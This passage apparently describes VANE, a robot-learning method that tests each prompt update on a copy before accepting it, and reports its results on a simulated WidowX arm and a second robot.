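VANE also tests each update before using it. It applies the update to a copy of the prompts while the original prompts keep controlling the robot. It then compares the two on the next few images and accepts the copy only if the prediction improves on the parts of the image that the model attends to most, does not get worse over the whole image, and improves in most of the individual comparisons. Because the copy does not control the robot during this check, it cannot influence the images used to judge it.

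On the simulated WidowX arm, VANE raised average success by 3.2 percentage points over the corresponding method without these additions. On a second robot, the gains varied with the task. The check can reject an update that fits only one moment, but it measures prediction error, so it can still accept an update that makes the robot worse at its task.
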